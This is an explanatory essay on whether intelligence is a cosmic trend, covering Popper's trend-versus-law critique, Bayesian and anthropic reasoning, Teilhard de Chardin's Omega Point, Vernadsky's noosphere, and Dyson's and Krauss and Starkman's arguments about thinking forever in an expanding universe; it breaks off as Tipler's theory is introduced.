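# Intelligence as a cosmic trend, and the evidence for claims about the far future

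## What is claimed about intelligence and the universe, and what could count as evidence

A cosmic trend claim is a claim that intelligence arises and grows as part of a general tendency of the universe. Most versions share the same story. The universe began as a hot, nearly uniform gas. Gravity gathered the gas into stars, the stars made heavier elements, and planets formed from the debris. On at least one planet, chemistry gave rise to life, some living things evolved nervous systems, and one species developed language, science and machines. In recent versions, the next step is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain, which then spreads from its home planet through the galaxy and beyond until it fills a mostly lifeless universe with thought.

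The story dates from the 1920s, when the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky each described a world that develops by stages from matter to life to mind. Physicists, engineers and AI researchers have since produced their own versions. Much of the story is ordinary science about the past that few people dispute, but the exciting claims about the future don't follow from it without further argument.

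### Five claims in one story

Someone who tells this story usually asserts at least five different things:

1. Complexity has risen in some places.
2. A law of nature makes it rise.
3. Intelligence is the expected outcome of the rise.
4. Intelligence can become vastly more powerful than it is today.
5. Intelligence will become vast and spread through space, or ought to.

Complexity here means how elaborately a system is organised. Scientists have no agreed measure of it, and different measures can rank the same systems differently. An onion has a much longer genome than a human being but fewer cell types. So even the modest claim about the past is incomplete until its author names a measure. It is then a historical claim like any other, and hardly anyone doubts some form of it for Earth, which began without cells and now has forests and cities.

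A law of rising complexity would have to cover cases that nobody has examined, so establishing one would take much more than the record of one planet. Even such a law would not make intelligence the expected outcome, since complexity might keep rising forever and produce only more intricate ecosystems. To know what to expect, we would want to know the share of life-bearing planets on which intelligence appears, which nobody knows.

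Whether intelligence can become vast is a separate question that depends on what physics and engineering allow. A biologist might think the human mind is a fluke that no other planet has repeated, and still think that engineers could build far better minds. This might happen through an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve the design of machines and their intelligence grows rapidly. The relevant evidence comes from calculations and experiments, and hardly at all from the history of galaxies. Arguing that intelligence will become vast requires further premises about survival, cost and motive. Arguing that it ought to requires a premise about what is valuable, which astronomy cannot supply.

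### Trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the standard account of what goes wrong when people forecast the future from the past. *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as articles in the 1940s and as a book in 1957, attacks the belief that history follows laws of development that can be used to predict its course. Popper called this belief historicism and thought it rests on confusing trends with laws.

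A law is universal, so whenever the stated conditions hold, the stated result follows. A trend is a pattern that has held so far, in a particular place over a particular period. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* includes, among its extracts, Popper's example of a thread that snaps. The law is that threads of this structure break under any weight above one pound, and the initial condition is that someone hung two pounds on this one. Together, these two statements explain the break and could have been used to predict it. An observer who knew neither statement and had only watched the thread hold half a pound all week would know a trend, but couldn't use it to predict what two pounds would do.

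Popper argued that a trend itself needs explaining and may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. He did not deny that trends exist or are useful. His example was Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production, which one should hardly expect to continue in a population that is shrinking fast, perhaps for reasons outside economics. Anyone extending a trend therefore has to find its conditions and give reasons to think they will last. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that we can never be certain we have found all the conditions.

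The rise of complexity on Earth depends on conditions of this kind. *Origins of Life* (Walker, 2017), a review of that field for physicists, estimates that the planet's habitable period will end in about 800 million years. An advocate of the cosmic story can reply that a technological species could leave before then. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering and about what the species will choose to do, and the long record of increasing complexity on Earth is not enough to support it.

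Popper argued that success in forecasting eclipses centuries ahead does not show that the course of history can be predicted, because the solar system is a special case. It repeats itself, and empty space isolates it from outside disturbance, so its conditions barely change. The evolution of life, however, happened only once. Testing a law about it would require new instances, which watching one process does not provide. Similarly, even the closest study of one caterpillar would not reveal that it will become a butterfly. Cosmology has this problem in an extreme form. Ellis (2008) observes in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* that there is only one universe to study and that nobody can alter its starting conditions to see what else might have happened.

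The problem is worse for the later steps of the story, where life and minds appear. Astronomers can observe great numbers of stars at different ages, so they can test an account of how stars form against many cases. But there is only one known instance of life, and one of technological civilization.

Popper also argued that nobody can scientifically foretell the course of history, because discoveries shape history and nobody can know today, by scientific means, what people will only discover tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by the blogger naimisha_forest, quotes Popper's own qualification that this argument applies only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence events. A forecast about the future of intelligence clearly meets that condition. The argument does not rule out conditional predictions, and Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies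 change, defends his work on that ground.

In the 1959 *Partisan Review* essay *Historical Laws*, the reviewer complained that he or she often could not tell who had ever held the theory Popper was attacking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown laws of social development to be impossible. Even if both objections are sound, the distinction between trends and laws still stands. Someone who thinks there is a law of rising complexity can state its conditions and point to other cases in which it has held.

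### Direction and purpose

Teleology means explaining a process by the goal it aims at. This is the right way to explain why a person is walking to the station. Some claims about a cosmic trend are openly teleological, and others become teleological through their choice of verbs, as when a writer describes the universe as striving for mind or waking up.

A past direction does not establish a goal, because processes without goals have directions too. A river reaches the sea by running downhill at each point. Natural selection can also produce a direction, with each change depending only on what helps organisms leave offspring at the time. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it, and they list reasons why it often does not favor greater intelligence. Intelligence can require more energy and delay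 maturity. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from a better capacity to learn. Much selection is also driven by contests unrelated to thought, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. On this account, brains grew in some lineages because the growth was useful under local conditions, which gives no reason to expect growth where it is not useful.

Evidence that the universe has a goal would have to show a mechanism that corrects departures from it. A thermostat, for example, returns a room to the set temperature after someone opens a window, and an engineer can find the part that makes the correction. Nobody has identified a comparable mechanism that steers the universe back towards intelligence after a setback. Even if somebody did, that would not show that the goal was good or that the process would reach it.

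### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence can favour a claim without making it likely, and a little arithmetic keeps the two apart. The prior probability of a claim is the probability one gives it before counting the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, connects them:

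odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose a reader gives odds of 1 to 100 (a probability of just under 1 per cent) to the claim that some law drives complexity upwards. The reader then learns of evidence that is ten times as likely if there is such a law as if there is not. The odds rise to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 per cent. This is good evidence. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) uses a scale due to Harold Jeffreys, on which a ratio above 10 counts as strong. Yet the claim is still probably false, and a second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would only bring the odds to even.

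A reader who began at even odds would have reached 10 to 1 after the first piece of evidence alone. Neither reader has made an arithmetic mistake, so a good deal of the disagreement about the far future may come from priors, and that kind of disagreement is hard to settle. The likelihood ratio is easier to argue about, provided that people estimate how probable the evidence is under both accounts. Writers on cosmic evolution often show that the facts fit their own account, but if the facts fit the rival account equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

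### The evidence of our own existence

The existence of intelligence on Earth may be almost no evidence for the cosmic story, though it is the most obvious fact in its favour, because of an observation selection effect. This is a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only in places and histories that produce observers. The physicist Brandon Carter stated the general principle in 1974 that whatever we observe has to be compatible with the conditions for our being here to observe it (quoted in *Cosmic Fine Tuning and the Multiverse Hypothesis*, 2012).

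Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, most planets with life go on to produce human-like intelligence. In the other, only one such planet in 10^1000 does, perhaps because evolution must pass through hard steps (transitions so improbable that their expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet). In either scenario, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors. Because this observation is certain in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1. Walker reasons similarly about the origin of life. With one sample, the data fit "life is common" and "life is rare" equally well, but a second, independent origin of life would strongly favour "common".

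The effect also weakens the case that life starts easily because it appeared early in Earth's history. Observers took nearly four billion years more to evolve. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, point out that if evolution needs that sort of time, observers must find that life began early on their planet, whether life starts easily or hardly ever. Facts that observers do not depend on are better evidence. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. If the only options are that it evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours, finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by a likelihood ratio of 100.

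Whitmire rejects the ratio of 1. He argues that life on Earth is old evidence, like three heads from a coin already tossed. The heads are still evidence about the coin, because we can ask how probable they were before the tosses. Whitmire asks the same about life on Earth before it began. He takes the probability as close to 1 if life starts easily and below 1/10 if it does not, which gives a ratio above 10. That ratio comes from how he defines "easy" and "hard", not from measurement. The coin also differs from the planet because somebody would have been there to see tails, while nobody would have been on Earth to see that life had not begun. Whitmire offers a closer analogy, in which a person's own existence is evidence about whether their parents used contraception.

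Whether our existence is evidence that life starts easily depends on how we describe it. "Life arose on this particular planet" is far more probable if life starts easily, whereas "life arose somewhere, and we are naturally there" is nearly certain either way, if the universe has enough planets. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) describes Carter's position as generally accepted but sides with Whitmire. Using our existence as a single data point, it excludes, at 95 per cent confidence, models that predict fewer than about 0.05 communicating civilizations in the whole observable universe. This lower limit is a weak constraint and falls far short of showing that the universe tends towards intelligence.

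This depends on an unsettled dispute about self-location, or how an observer should reason from being one of many possible observers. Shulman and Bostrom use an imaginary coin toss to compare two rules. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand, each alone in a numbered room. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist in your class, such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". Before you see your room number, heads and tails remain equally likely, because everyone in the class is in your position either way. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, so tails becomes a hundred times as likely as heads.

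Applied to evolution, the Self-Sampling Assumption gives the fact of our existence a ratio of 1. The Self-Indication Assumption gives it a ratio of about 10^1000 in favour of easy intelligence, enough to outweigh any contrary evidence biologists could realistically collect. Many people will take that as a reason to distrust the rule, though its defenders accept such results. In any case, the rule gives little support to the cosmic story. Shulman and Bostrom note that, other things equal, it favours universes in which civilizations arise often and then fail to colonise space, since colonists might have occupied the Earth before humans could evolve. With answers as far apart as 1, 10 and 10^1000, it seems unwise to rest a claim about the cosmos on our existence alone. A ratio near 1 is the cautious working figure, so support for the claim has to come from other evidence.

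### Four questions for any such claim

The claim that "the universe tends towards complexity" is imprecise because it lacks a measure of complexity, a region and a period. Two people can agree with it and still expect entirely different futures. A usable version includes all three and keeps the same measure throughout.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises his view that scientific theories entail predictions which later observations might show to be false. If an advocate of the claim that intelligence is a cosmic trend treats every advance as confirmation, every collapse as a temporary setback and every long standstill as preparation, no possible history could count against the claim. Forecasts with dates are the easiest to check, and researchers have checked how some of them turned out.

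Evidence for a law of rising complexity is weaker if the author chose it after seeing the results, even though the published graph may be identical. For example, there might be twenty independent measures of complexity, each with a one in ten chance of showing a rise even if no law is at work. If a scientist names one of them in advance and it rises, the likelihood ratio in favour of a law can be as high as 10. If the scientist looks through all twenty and reports one that rose, the ratio is at most about 1.14, because the chance of finding at least one rise without any law is about 88 per cent.

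The record of life covers roughly four billion years on one planet. It can support claims about that planet's past and, together with a known mechanism, claims about similar planets. A forecast about other galaxies or the next trillion years also needs physics that holds at those distances and times, and some reason to think that whoever is able to spread will survive long enough to do so and will want to.

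## Teilhard de Chardin and the universe that develops towards mind

Teilhard, a Jesuit, made the best-known claim that intelligence is a cosmic trend in *The Phenomenon of Man* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1955). He spent about twenty years in China, where he worked with the team that found the Peking Man fossils. He finished the manuscript in 1938, but his order would not let him publish it. The Jesuits' rule on permission to publish bound only living authors, so the book came out in France in 1955, the year he died, and became a bestseller. In the preface, Teilhard asks readers to treat it "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", so it is fair to ask which steps in its argument rest on observation.

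### From the inner side of matter to the Omega Point

Teilhard begins with human consciousness, which nobody doubts. A person has both an inner life and a body that others can measure. Teilhard calls these the "within" and the "without", and he claims that all matter has both. He reasons by analogy with radium, an apparent anomaly that led physicists to change their picture of matter in general. He argues that an oddity in nature is always the strong form of something that exists everywhere, usually too faintly to notice. Since human consciousness is such an oddity, he concludes that every particle must have some trace of it.

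We observe that people are conscious, but the rest of this step is a doubtful postulate. Some properties appear only when parts come together. A single molecule of water, for example, is neither liquid nor solid. Radioactivity is also a poor precedent, because physicists can detect it and have found that many kinds of atom show no sign of it. Some philosophers still defend panpsychism, the view that all matter has a mental aspect, but no instrument detects one.

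Teilhard next introduces what he calls the law of complexity and consciousness. Of any two beings, he writes, the one with the more developed consciousness will have the richer and better organised body. He adds that the universe passes from a state with a vast number of simple particles, each with hardly any inner life, to a state with fewer and far more complex groupings that have much more. So the law combines a correlation with a direction of change, and the correlation could hold even if complexity were falling. Teilhard presents the law as the result of three observations, but two of them describe the inner side of matter before there was life, which nobody has observed.

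To explain what drives this change, Teilhard explicitly assumes ("We shall assume") that all energy is psychic and has two components. Tangential energy, which is roughly what physicists mean by energy, links a thing to others of the same complexity. Radial energy draws it towards greater complexity. When particles with spare tangential energy combine into a more complex arrangement, their radial energy rises, which makes further arrangements possible, and the process repeats. He does not expect to find a conversion rate between physical energy and thought, since the same slice of bread can fuel very different thoughts.

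Teilhard notices that his scheme makes the total energy of the universe grow, which contradicts the law of conservation of energy. He replies that the increase becomes appreciable only in highly complex beings such as humans. Scientists can check this, and physiologists had already made the relevant measurements. In the 1890s, Wilbur Atwater and Edward Rosa began shutting volunteers in a sealed chamber and comparing the energy in their food with the energy that came out. The two amounts agreed to within about 1 per cent. A defender could say that the extra energy is too small to measure or is not physical, but then it no longer explains anything a physicist could observe.

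To find a direction in the history of life, Teilhard ranks animals by their nervous systems. He picks this measure because we know from our own case that brains accompany inner life. He finds that mammals have larger and more folded brains than other vertebrates, that placental mammals rank above marsupials, and that early placentals mostly had smaller and simpler brains than later ones. In insects, too, nerve centres become concentrated towards the head. He concludes that the growth of nervous tissue gives evolution a direction and proves that it has one.

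Much of this is good palaeontology, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A botanist who ranked plants by height would find an equally clear direction from moss to redwood. Unlike the botanist, Teilhard had a reason for choosing brains as his measure, but he already knew the fossil record when he chose it.

In Teilhard's account, consciousness turns back on itself in human beings, so that they know that they know. He treats this as a change of state, like water coming to the boil, and thinks it changed the whole planet. Geologists already described the Earth as a set of layers, including the biosphere, or layer of living things. Teilhard adds the noosphere (from *noos*, Greek for mind), a thinking layer that spread over the biosphere as humans did. The spread of people and factories is easy to observe, but the claim that they form a single layer with an inner life of its own is a further postulate.

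The last step is the Omega Point, a future state in which human minds unite in one higher consciousness while each remains itself. The mechanism depends on the Earth being round, because people cannot spread out for ever on a sphere. As their numbers grow and communications improve, they are pressed together and their ideas meet more often. Teilhard quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who suggested that if thousands of millions of cells can produce a mind by co-operating, perhaps humanity could too. This comparison makes the idea conceivable, but brains work as wholes because natural selection favoured bodies whose cells co-operated, and there has been no such selection among competing humanities.

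In later versions of the cosmic story, intelligence spreads through the galaxy. On Teilhard's account, this would seem to release the pressure that produces Omega. The physicist Frank Tipler later borrowed the name Omega Point for a quite different theory about the end of the universe.

### Vernadsky's noosphere

Vernadsky used the same word for something much easier to study. He probably took it from the philosopher Édouard Le Roy, a friend of Teilhard's. Vernadsky had lectured in Paris on biogeochemistry, the study of how living things move chemical elements around the planet. In his scheme, the Earth was first a sphere of lifeless matter, then life transformed it, and now human thought and work are transforming it again. He gave metal as one example. Aluminium hardly ever occurs in nature as a pure metal, but industry now makes millions of tonnes of it.

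This claim is about quantities, and it has held up well. Factories now take nitrogen out of the air on a scale comparable with all the natural processes on land, and we can explain this without supposing that matter has an inner side. Vernadsky also expected reason to take charge of the process, but the chemistry does not support that, because a species can change the planet without reason directing the change. Microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen more than two billion years ago, a greater chemical change than any humans have made, and they did it without thinking.

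### Huxley's defence and Medawar's attack

The 1959 English translation opens with an introduction by the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley, who had known Teilhard for nearly ten years. Huxley praises the book as a synthesis whose speculation is based on a mass of fact and disciplined by logic, but he has reservations. He would rather call complexity a precondition of mind than its cause. He thinks Teilhard may have paid too little attention to genetics and natural selection, finds the account of Omega unclear, and cannot follow the attempt to reconcile evolution with the supernatural parts of Christianity.

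Huxley defends the account of human history most firmly. Birds have split into about 8,500 species, while humans have remained one, because migration and intermarriage kept mixing populations that had begun to diverge. Cultures mix too, and people pass on what they learn, so knowledge accumulates. This is a reasonable description of one species, and it does not depend on the existence of radial energy.

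The immunologist Peter Medawar reviewed Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man* for the journal *Mind* in 1961 and called most of the book nonsense. His review is very funny and often unkind, but it makes specific objections. Teilhard uses words such as energy, tension and dimension as metaphors while relying on the authority they have in physics. He writes that complexity increases in geometrical progression, although it is not the kind of quantity that can do so. He claims that every line of descent evolves towards better brains, "except only in those in which it does not occur". Medawar also objects that no scientific evidence shows that evolution has a main track.

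The first objection is largely right. Teilhard does admit that his two energies are an assumption and not a truly satisfactory solution, which Medawar does not mention. But radial energy is supposed to rearrange matter, which a metaphor cannot do. The second objection was fair at the time, since a geometrical progression needs numbers and Teilhard gives none. Researchers have since proposed numerical measures of complexity, so it now counts against his book more than against the general idea.

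Medawar also offered a more modest reading of "radial energy" as the amount of information that an organism's genes carry. In that sense the notion is respectable, and the amount has often increased. But he thought that treating this information as a measure of consciousness was a mere conceit.

### What the law would rule out

The third objection is the most serious, and it can be tested by asking what observation would show the law to be false. The correlation between complexity and consciousness is hard to test because Teilhard does not measure the two separately. He knows his own consciousness directly and learns of other people's through language, but he estimates an animal's from the development of its brain, so he could never find an animal with a highly developed brain and a dim mind. A very large and intricate crystal would not count against the law either, because he considers only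 structures with a proper centre.

The claim about direction looks more open to objection. Plants have lived on Earth for hundreds of millions of years without evolving a brain. Teilhard leaves them out because they have no nervous system to follow, but he adds in a footnote that insect-trapping plants show the plant kingdom also serving the rise of consciousness. He therefore counts plants only when they support his law. He admits that insects seem not to have advanced for long ages, and explains that their external skeletons keep them small and that their behaviour hardens into reflex. These explanations may be good, but they describe local conditions under which brains stop growing, which is what one would expect if brains grow only where they are useful.

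Some lineages have lost neural complexity. Myxozoans, tiny parasites of fish, descend from relatives of the jellyfish but have lost all their nerve cells. Teilhard allows for rare exceptions but doesn't say how rare, so no number of them could refute his claim. He does call the rise of brains irreversible, which would be false on Earth if every large-brained animal died out and none evolved again, though nobody would be left here to record it.

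So the law rules out very little that anyone could observe. The fossil record that Teilhard relies on is also about as likely under ordinary natural selection as under a hidden drive towards mind, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi similarly objected that the book was so ambiguous that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm, in a passage reproduced in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023).

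### Development without a purpose

An embryo develops towards an adult form without any purpose, and it can even correct departures from that path. If an experimenter separates the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, each can grow into a complete larva. Biologists can explain this without invoking a goal, because the embryo inherits its genes from a long line of ancestors that developed and reproduced successfully.

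The futurist John Smart and the philosopher Clément Vidal have proposed that something similar may be true of the universe. They call the idea an "evo-devo universe", after the branch of biology that studies evolution and development together. In Smart's version, evolutionary processes are the ones that vary and are hard to predict, and developmental processes are the ones that reach much the same result each time. Identical twins have different fingerprints but the same general build. Smart suggests that the details of history are like the fingerprints, while life, intelligence and technology are like the build. Intelligence would then have a job in the life cycle, which is to help the universe reproduce. (Smart also suggests that advanced civilizations turn inwards and vanish from view, his transcension hypothesis.)

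For this to work, universes need to have parents. The physicist Lee Smolin had proposed in 1992 that they do, in a theory called cosmological natural selection. It goes as follows:

1. Every black hole gives rise to a new universe.
2. The new universe inherits the parent's physical constants, such as the masses of particles, with small random changes.
3. Universes whose constants produce more black holes have more offspring.
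4. After many generations, most universes have constants that are very good at making black holes.

If our universe is typical, nearly any small change to its constants should reduce the number of black holes. Smolin therefore predicted that the heaviest neutron stars, the dense remains of collapsed stars, should be no more than about 1.6 times as massive as the Sun, because a low limit lets more dead stars collapse into black holes. Astronomers have since measured neutron stars of about twice the Sun's mass, which counts against the theory, or at least against the nuclear physics Smolin combined with it. Teilhard's law made no prediction that observations could contradict in this way.

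Intelligence plays no part in Smolin's theory, and adding it makes the theory harder to believe. Intelligent beings would have to make new universes, or black holes that produce them, and pass on constants that lead to intelligence again. They would also have to make a large number of them. Astronomers estimate that our galaxy contains about a hundred million black holes left by dead stars. A civilization that made a hundred universes would add one universe for every million that formed anyway, and selection on such a small advantage would be extremely slow.

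The main weakness of the analogy is that there is only one universe to study, a problem Ellis noted for cosmology in general. Nobody has observed a parent or sibling universe, so we cannot tell which features of ours recur across universes and which are accidents. Smart and Vidal can look for repetition inside our universe, for example in traits that evolved independently in several lineages. Such repetition is evidence about what tends to happen under our laws of physics. But the same laws acting in similar conditions would produce it even in a universe with no parent, so it gives little reason to believe in the life cycle. Smart called his main paper on the subject a framework for speculations.

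### Intelligence as a property of a planet

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) make a more recent proposal that covers only planets and leaves out the life cycle. In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, they define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that a planet's inhabitants acquire and apply on a planetary scale, and that becomes part of how the planet's systems work. They acknowledge Vernadsky's influence, and their definition, which does not require the planet to have an inner life, is closer to his noosphere than to Teilhard's.

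They describe four stages. In an immature biosphere, life does not yet strongly shape the planet as a whole. In a mature biosphere, life and the air, oceans and rocks regulate one another. In an immature technosphere, where they place Earth today, technology alters the planet without keeping it in a condition that the technology can survive. In a mature technosphere, civilization would deliberately help maintain the systems it depends on.

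The ozone layer shows how one might look for the difference. Chemists found that certain industrial gases were destroying it, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer has begun to recover. Knowledge therefore changed a planetary system, and instruments can measure the change. The harm from carbon dioxide has also been known for decades, but its concentration is still rising. An observer could therefore say that Earth has planetary intelligence in one respect and lacks it in another. Nobody could make that distinction about the noosphere in Teilhard's sense.

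Critics of the scheme can reasonably ask whether a network of microbes "knows" anything. The first three stages come from the history of one planet, and nobody has observed the fourth. But there are many planets, unlike universes, and astronomers can study the atmospheres of some that orbit other stars. The scheme also doesn't require planets to progress through the stages. A planet could stay at the second stage until its star dies, and Earth could fall back from the third.

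## Dyson and Tipler on whether intelligence can last forever

A species that left its planet in time would still have to cope with the end of the universe. In 1854 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the universe was heading for a heat death, in which everything reaches the same temperature and no energy is left that can do work. Much of what scientists have since written about the far future is a struggle with this idea, according to Ćirković, in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*. (Physical eschatology is the study of the far future by means of physics.)

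The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for intelligence to go on thinking forever in a universe that keeps expanding, and the physicist Frank Tipler proposed one for a universe that collapses. At most one of these proposals can fit our universe. Unlike Teilhard's law, both depend on how the universe expands, which astronomers can investigate.

### Dyson's plan for a cooling universe

*Time without end* (Dyson, 1979) was partly a reply to the physicist Steven Weinberg, who had written that the universe seems more pointless the more we understand it. Dyson answered that nobody can work out the long-range future without including what life and intelligence might do, so he tried to calculate whether they could survive.

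Dyson assumed that the laws of physics do not change, that we already know the relevant ones, and that protons never decay. He had good evidence that the laws are constant. About two billion years ago, a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon ran as a natural nuclear reactor, and the atoms it left behind show that nuclear and electrical forces cannot have changed by more than a few parts in 10^18 per year. He admitted that he could have no such evidence that we already know the laws that matter in the remote future. Physicists have since watched large tanks of water for decades without seeing a proton decay. Their results put the proton's average lifetime above 10^34 years for the best-studied kinds of decay, but Dyson's assumption requires an infinite lifetime.

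Dyson also had to assume that consciousness depends only on structure. A mind could then exist in some other material, perhaps a cloud of charged dust grains like the one in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. If consciousness depends on the particular substances in our brains, it needs warmth and liquid water, and it ends when the fuel runs out.

The central step in Dyson's argument is what he calls the biological scaling hypothesis. It concerns a copy of a creature in which every energy is smaller by the same factor, living in surroundings that are colder by that factor. In quantum mechanics, smaller energies mean slower changes, so the copy would pass through the same states as the original, but more slowly. Dyson supposes that it would be alive and have the same experiences. Life would need a new design for each stage of the cold, and Dyson does not mean that an existing animal could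 simply be chilled. A lizard's metabolism, for example, falls much more steeply than its temperature. Dyson acknowledges that no experiment can test the hypothesis at present.

If it is true, a creature's experience of time depends on its temperature:

u = f ∫ T dt

Here u is the number of moments of consciousness the creature has had, and T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). The constant f is 1/(300 kelvin-seconds), so a human body at about 300 kelvins has one moment per second. At 3 kelvins, each moment would last 100 seconds.

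Dyson measures the complexity of a creature by Q, the entropy (disorder, counted in bits) that it produces in each moment. A person gives off about 200 watts of heat, which makes Q about 10^23 bits. For humanity as a whole he takes 10^33. The power that a creature or society uses is then

P = k f Q T²

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Temperature appears twice because a colder creature spends less energy on each bit and also gets through fewer bits per second. If a society cools to a tenth of its temperature, it thinks at a tenth of the speed on a hundredth of the power, so each thought costs a tenth as much.

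This allows the society to have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy. Suppose the temperature falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the age of the universe. The society's thoughts then add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that eventually passes any finite number. Its energy use adds up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never reaches 1.65.

Unfortunately, the society also has to get rid of its heat. Dyson shows that the power a body can radiate has an upper limit proportional to N T³, where N is the number of electrons in it. Halving the temperature cuts the heat produced to a quarter, but it cuts the heat that can escape to an eighth. Below a certain temperature the society would warm itself up faster than it could cool down:

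T > (Q/N) × 10^-12 kelvin

For a society as complex as ours, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere, the limit is about 10^-21 kelvin. Even at that temperature, a society that can't cool any further uses energy at a fixed rate, so its store eventually runs out.

Dyson's way round this is hibernation. The society is active for only a fraction g of the time, while its radiator goes on shedding heat all the time. The formulas become

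u = f ∫ g T dt

P = k f Q g T²

T > (Q/N) × 10^-12 kelvin × g

Because the last limit now shrinks with g, the society can keep cooling if it sleeps for longer and longer. Dyson lets g and T both fall as t^(-α). The society then has infinitely many moments if α is at most 1/2, and it uses a finite amount of energy if α is greater than 1/3. His example, α = 3/8, meets both conditions.

Dyson calculates that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need a total of 6 × 10^37 ergs to keep going forever. He compares this with eight hours of the Sun's output, though at the measured output it is closer to four and a half. He adds that the energy in a galaxy could support a society about 10^24 times as complex as ours. Thinking would be slow because, in his example, the number of moments of thought grows as the fourth root of time. By the time the universe was ten thousand times its present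 age, that number would have grown only tenfold.

Someone who lives forever with a finite memory must keep forgetting, which Dyson found highly unsatisfactory. A digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms has a fixed capacity. An analogue memory stores information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars recede, this angle can be measured to more and more decimal places, so the memory's capacity grows with the logarithm of time.

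Dyson's argument supports a claim about what physics permits under stated assumptions. It doesn't show that anybody will survive long enough to use the plan or want to sleep for most of eternity. Dyson thought his hopeful answers perhaps only reflected his "optimistic philosophical bias", and he expected observation to settle which kind of universe we live in.

### Krauss and Starkman's reply

In 1998, two teams of astronomers who had measured distant exploding stars reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists call the cause, whatever it is, dark energy. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that does not thin out as space expands.

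Two years later, Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, worked out how a cosmological constant would affect Dyson's plan. The constant creates a horizon around every observer. Space beyond about 18 billion light years recedes so quickly that nothing sent from there now can ever reach us. Galaxies outside our local supercluster move towards this horizon, and their light is stretched by a further factor of about 5,000 every 150 billion years. After a little over two trillion years, nobody here could detect them. A civilization can therefore only ever reach a finite amount of energy.

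Dyson had planned for a finite supply, so this alone does not rule out his proposal. The more serious problem is that the horizon gives off faint radiation whose temperature never falls. The same kind of theory that predicts radiation from black holes predicts this radiation, but nobody has detected it. Its temperature is roughly 2 × 10^-30 kelvin, given the cosmological constant that astronomers infer. A society could keep itself colder than that only by running a refrigerator, which uses energy.

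In Dyson's formulas, one moment uses an amount of energy k Q T, which can approach zero if T can. If T has a floor, every moment needs at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store lasts for a finite number of moments. For a society of humanity's present complexity, the 6 × 10^37 ergs that Dyson allotted for eternity would last for at most about 10^50 moments. That is still an enormous number, since theage of the universe is less than 10^18 seconds.

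Krauss and Starkman go further and argue that life must end in any universe that expands forever, even without a cosmological constant. They give several reasons:

- A hibernating society needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and if it breaks while everyone is asleep, nobody will wake up to repair it.
- As radiation thins out, a cold body eventually stops exchanging heat with its surroundings.
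- Quantum systems gain and lose energy in steps. Once the typical heat energy is much smaller than the smallest step, a system of fixed size can hardly radiate at all.
- A finite system has a finite number of states, so it must eventually erase memories or repeat itself. Erasing information produces heat.

These arguments are less secure than the one about the cosmological constant. Any clock may fail, but failure is not inevitable if the chance of it shrinks fast enough from one sleep to the next. The total chance over infinite time can then stay well below certainty. Krauss and Starkman state, but do not derive, that a finite clock cannot achieve this. Their point about finite states is harder to avoid, but it assumes that thinking is computation with discrete states.

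Dyson disputed that assumption. As the philosopher Clément Vidal reports in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that digital life could not last forever but argued that analogue life could. A dust cloud like Hoyle's does not have to stay the same size. If it spreads out as the universe cools, its energy steps shrink too, so they need not freeze it. Krauss and Starkman had mentioned such growth as the only escape from the problem of energy steps, but warned that it would bring other difficulties.

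Nobody knows whether a mind could work that way, and working that way would help only in a universe without a lowest temperature. *The Beginning and the End* also reports that Dyson conceded in 2004 that his scenario does not work if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

Resolving the disagreement therefore depends mostly on measuring whether dark energy is a cosmological constant. If it is, Krauss and Starkman are right that the number of thoughts is finite. They put the resulting limits at more than 10^50 to 10^100 years, and they note that the death of stars or the decay of matter might become important sooner. They leave open one speculative escape, in which a future civilization creates new universes and moves information into them.

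### The final anthropic principle and Tipler's Omega Point

Dyson had also considered a universe that stops expanding and collapses, which he said gave him claustrophobia. He calculated that life there could never speed up enough to fit infinite experience into the time available, and that even a finite amount of experience would take infinite energy if it lasted until the end. Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, read the paper and wondered whether that obstacle was real.

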